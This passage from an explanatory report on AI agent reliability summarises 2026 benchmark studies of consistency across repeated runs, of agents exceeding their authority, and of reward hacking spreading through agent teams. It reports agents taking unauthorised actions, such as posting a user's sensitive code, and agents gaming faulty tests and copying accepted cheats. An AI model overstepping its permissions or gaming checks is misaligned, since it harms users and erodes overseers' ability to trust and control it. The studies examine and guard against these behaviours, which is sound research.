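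Explicit limits greatly reduced engagement with the real company's site in the same experiment. Without them, Opus 4.7 engaged with the site in about 69 percent of reruns. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23 percent, and most of that was reading. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. This was one model in one situation, so it doesn't prove that an instruction would have stopped Haiku, but it suggests that the models can follow a clear boundary.

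The defaults should also be part of the harness, because an agent can misjudge what its action will do. Software can't always distinguish a search from a submission either. For pages where it can't, the tester could use a saved copy of the site inside a sandbox, where a tip about a murder wouldn't reach anyone. Copies omit some features of live sites, such as pages that change after each click, so the results would be somewhat less realistic, but that is worth accepting to avoid involving strangers in a test they never agreed to.

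Blocking by default is harder to justify in ordinary work. Ending a test early wastes some of Anthropic's computing time, but an assistant that stops at every unfamiliar form is little use for booking a dentist's appointment. The employees who preferred the less cautious Mythos 5 had a valid complaint. For such work, the harness could ask the user before sending anything to a new recipient, then remember the answer for that recipient only. The suspension of live web access doesn't cover the cases in Anthropic's October report that came from internal use rather than evaluations.

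## Tests of whether more capable agents are more reliable

Incident reports lack failure rates, but researchers can measure them in laboratory tests by giving an agent the same task many times and counting every result. By late 2026 several groups had done so, with mixed results on whether more capable models are more consistent and better at keeping to the limits set for them.

### What an average success rate hides

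Suppose a refund agent has a 90 percent chance of handling each case correctly, and one result doesn't affect the next. Its chance of getting eight cases in a row right is 0.9^8, or 43 percent. Under the same assumptions, an agent that has a 99 percent chance of getting each step of a long task right has a 0.99^100, or 37 percent, chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

An agent's failures are seldom spread evenly across tasks. It may succeed every time on some tasks, fail every time on others and give mixed results on the rest, as METR found with GPT-5. Researchers therefore report both how often an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts and how often it succeeds in all of them.

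Steps within a task aren't independent either. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 jobs in simulated business software. The models completed the longest chains 33 percentage points more often than they would have if errors were independent. Part of the gap may come from the test's design, because few jobs depended on earlier ones and successful runs often made fewer calls than there were jobs. Agents can also notice and fix mistakes, which the multiplication leaves out. The 37 percent figure is therefore more useful as a warning about long tasks than as a forecast.

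Small improvements per step also matter more as tasks get longer. Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent increases the chance of getting 100 steps right from 37 to 90 percent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Its experiments used a simple task with fewer possible actions than real work.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

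The broadest study of reliability is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, such as finding facts on the web, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, which simulates airline customers who want to change or cancel bookings.

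| Dimension | How the researchers measured it | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task, compared by result, actions and cost | Little |
| Robustness | Accuracy with reworded instructions, changed data formats or failing tools, relative to normal accuracy | Modest gains with rewording; most models already coped with the rest |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matched its results | Confidence closer to the average success rate; mixed results at picking out failures |
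| Safety | How often and how seriously the agent broke rules, as judged by an AI model | Markedly fewer violations |

Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, while the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

This result depends partly on how the researchers defined consistency. If an agent passes a task in a share p of its runs, its score for consistent results is (2p − 1)². With five runs, an agent that passes all five scores 1, one that passes four scores 0.36, and one that passes three scores 0.04. But an agent that fails all five also scores 1. If an older model fails all five runs and a newer one passes four, the score falls from 1 to 0.36, even though most deployers would prefer the newer model.

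The formula separates the pattern of failures from their number, as Rabanser and colleagues intended, so a flat score doesn't show that newer agents fail as often as older ones. The overall score also leaves out safety, because an average could hide rare disasters. Safety was one of the areas where newer models clearly improved, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

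Other findings don't depend on that formula. Many agents did worse when researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. If an agent's confidence is no better than chance, a shop couldn't use it to decide which refunds a clerk should check.

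All this might not matter if agents were accurate enough. In *New Paper*, which describes an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need to be right 99.9 to 99.999 percent of the time. At those rates, an agent handling 500 refund requests a day would make one mistake every two to 200 days. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach this accuracy, because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. They call their findings tentative.

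### Repeated runs of newer models

Later tests give stronger evidence that reliability can improve as models do. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports tests in which models attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46 percent of single attempts, and its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, averaged over the tasks, was 12 percent. The corresponding figures for GPT-6 Astra were 58 percent and 47 percent, so the chance of succeeding 20 times in a row rose much more than the single-attempt success rate.

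If GPT-6 Astra had had the same 58 percent chance on every task, its chance of 20 successes in a row would have been about 1 in 50,000. It must therefore have succeeded almost every time on many tasks and failed often on others, which is much easier for a deployer to plan around. Not all models showed this gain. Kimi K3 solved 94 percent of the tasks at least once, but its chance of 20 successes in a row was 18 percent. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 87 and 22 percent.

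The most capable model and the most consistent one can also differ. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar codebases, Claude Opus 5.5 completely solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved 36. But GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks in all five runs, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 would therefore be more useful to a team that can check several attempts and keep the best, while consistency matters more when an agent has only one chance to get a task right, such as paying the correct customer.

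Such reversals may be limited. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on building video games, reports a correlation of 0.90 between models' rankings by success in one run and by success in all five, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The model that does best in one run is therefore likely to be among the most consistent. Even so, the success rate was about 31 percentage points lower when agents had to succeed in all five runs than when they had to succeed in at least one.

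Single runs also hide differences in consistency between models. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under the same conditions. Scores varied between runs on 18 percent of tasks for the most consistent agent, a GPT Sol model, and on 46 percent for the least consistent, a Claude Sonnet model.

### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can finish its task every time and still do things that nobody authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures unauthorised actions separately from task success. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and developed them into 286 test tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. During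 one run, the agent found the fix but also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

The researchers ran every task with four models in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort (how much the model reasons before it acts). Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the 24 combinations.

| Model | Completed the task | Exceeded its authority |
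|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8% | 23.7% |

Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between completing tasks and exceeding authority across the 24 combinations. Even among completed runs, 19.1 percent included an unauthorised action, so completing a task is no evidence that the agent stayed within its authority. The result is weaker evidence about capability in general, because three of the four models completed about 95 percent of the tasks, and so differed little in capability.

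More reasoning barely changed the overall rate of overstepping, which was 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort. The rate fell from 17.0 to 13.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol but rose from 16.2 to 19.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.

Every task in Zhang and colleagues' test recreates or adapts a situation in which an agent had already exceeded its authority, and adds some pressure to do so again, such as a vague instruction or a tempting shortcut. They write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them, but results from such tasks don't support that for ordinary use. Even for these tasks, the figure could be too low, because the researchers counted only unauthorised actions they had listed in advance. It is more useful for comparing agents under the same pressure.

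In matched tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5 percent of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6 percent of runs when an outsider had planted malicious instructions. A deployer that defends only against attackers would therefore miss many of the cases in which agents overstep.

Repeated runs revealed more overstepping than single runs. Each combination attempted 30 tasks three times. Agents finished within their limits in 75.7 percent of individual runs, and in all three runs in 63.6 percent of cases. If every run had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be 43 percent, so the failures were concentrated in particular cases. In 24 percent of cases, the agent overstepped at least once in three attempts.

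### Stating the limits, asking the user and enforcing a rule

Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the unauthorised actions technically possible, so their study can't show what enforced limits would achieve. They also didn't compare clearer instructions with vaguer ones. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison in a benchmark of 500 coding scenarios. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of the passwords for a live system.

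Each scenario came in two versions, identical except that only one included a passage stating what the user permitted. In a paired test, Claude Code never overstepped with the passage and overstepped in 17.1 percent of runs without it. Removing the passage increased overstepping by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model that the researchers compared across harnesses.

Qu and colleagues treat telling an agent its boundary as a problem for testing, because the agent then no longer needs to infer it. Telling it is useful to deployers, since one paragraph may prevent many unwanted actions. But these tasks were short, and when Anthropic reran Mythos 5, a statement of scope lost much of its effect within a few turns.

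The harness made an even larger difference. Qu and colleagues describe OpenHands as a harness that asks before it continues, and agents in it overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs. In three more permissive harnesses, the range was 5.4 to 27.7 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate varied from 1.1 to 27.7 percent depending on the harness. But the score doesn't measure whether the agent finished the job, so a harness that stops early has an advantage.

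In the study by Zhang and colleagues, OpenHands did only slightly better than the other harnesses, with 18.1 percent compared with 19.6 and 19.7 (lower is better). Its benefit in the coding test therefore probably came from how it handled permission there, and a deployer who installs OpenHands with different settings may not get the same benefit.

Zhang and colleagues found less overstepping in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing (14.0 percent) than in other runs (21.6 percent). This is only a correlation, and in 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both asked a question and overstepped, the first question came after the first unauthorised action. The simulated user also always refused unauthorised requests, whereas the people in Yan's experiment often approved them.

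How well an enforced limit works depends on who writes it and whether it can be waived. Among the first 94 participants Yan analysed, those who wrote standing rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action. Most of their rules were "ask" rather than "never" rules, so the participants could still waive them.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents often work in teams, and a model that follows the rules when working alone may break them when working with others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six models. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording the design and predictions before collecting the results.

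Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited special tricks to pass the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

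When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated, compared with 33 percent of agents in teams in the first round, before they had seen each other's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members without it cheated in 4 of 68.

From the second round, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. Of those that saw a cheat marked "accepted", 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. These figures come from GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three models:

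| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The much older GPT-4.1 cheated least when the record contained no cheat, so newer models weren't always more honest. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. In another, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent with an added line about an audit that had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised it.

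Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows other agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission but leaves working code in the record for them to copy. In the experiments with automatic labels, honest code was also marked "rejected" because it failed the faulty test, so the label gave agents no reason to prefer honest work. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might work better, but Vaid didn't test this.

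Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early enough. When the record didn't say whether the system had accepted the cheat, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. After the system had accepted a cheat, however, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, so that cheats are less likely to be labeled as accepted.

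The spread of cheating also had limits. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On the next problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat again later in the same conversation (70 percent, compared with 32 percent), but this difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Starting new tasks with fresh agents could be an easy precaution.

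Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't measure how often cheating starts in ordinary teams. They still show that testing agents one at a time can miss behaviour that appears in groups, as it did among the OpenAI agents that shared a message board.

### Scale, training and the harness

The best evidence that better models make fewer errors is the growth in unbroken runs between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. The best evidence that they overstep less is the fall in rule violations that Rabanser and colleagues measured, along with Claude Opus 5.5's clean record in Vaid's tests. None of these results shows that larger scale caused the improvement, because the companies changed their models' training at the same time.

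Rabanser and colleagues come closest to comparing models by size. The larger models in their study were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often equally or more consistent. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. The models were commercial and also differed in training, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

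Training for good behaviour could plausibly explain Claude Opus 5.5's record. The model clearly detected the faulty tests, so its honesty wasn't just an inability to cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. In Anthropic's own comparison, the more capable Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully less often than Mythos 5, which also suggests that training can matter more than capability.

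The effect of the harness is easier to establish because researchers can change it while keeping the model fixed. Qu and colleagues found that changing the harness shifted one model's overstepping rate by almost 27 percentage points, while changing the model within one harness shifted the rate by at most 16. Zhang and colleagues found larger differences between models, whose averages differed by about 8 points, than between harnesses, whose averages differed by less than 2. The two studies are compatible if a harness matters mainly when it changes what an agent may do without asking. OpenAI also changed the harness before its reported hundredfold drop, but it changed the prompt too.

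### How laboratory tasks differ from real work

Most benchmarks are tidier than a real office. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares clean tasks with versions that contain realistic hazards, over 202,290 runs. The five strongest models scored 92.9 percent on the clean tasks and 46.3 percent on the hazardous versions, while the five weakest lost about half as many percentage points. For 12 of the 13 models that made four attempts, the best of four attempts at the harder version was worse than a single attempt at the clean one. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well with faulty tools, but they acknowledge that they tested a narrower set of problems.

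Laboratory tasks are also short. Zhang and colleagues gave each agent five minutes and 35 turns, too little time for it to forget an attendance policy or lose an instruction from a full context window. Their simulated user also gave consistent answers, whereas real users get tired and change their minds.

Other differences make agents look worse in the laboratory than they would be in use. Benchmarks of overstepping use situations chosen to tempt the agent and leave the forbidden action possible, whereas a careful deployer would block it. These tests also count an unauthorised deletion the same whether or not a backup exists. A benchmark rate is therefore not an estimate of how much money or data a company would lose.

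A deployer can get closer to that estimate by testing the agent on its own cases. The shop could take 50 past refund requests, including some awkward ones, and run each 20 times against a copy of its payment system. It would reword the customers' messages in some runs and make the order lookup fail in others, then repeat all 1,000 runs with the £100 limit enforced. If the agent handled 45 requests correctly every time and the other five only sometimes, the shop would know which kinds of request to send to a clerk.
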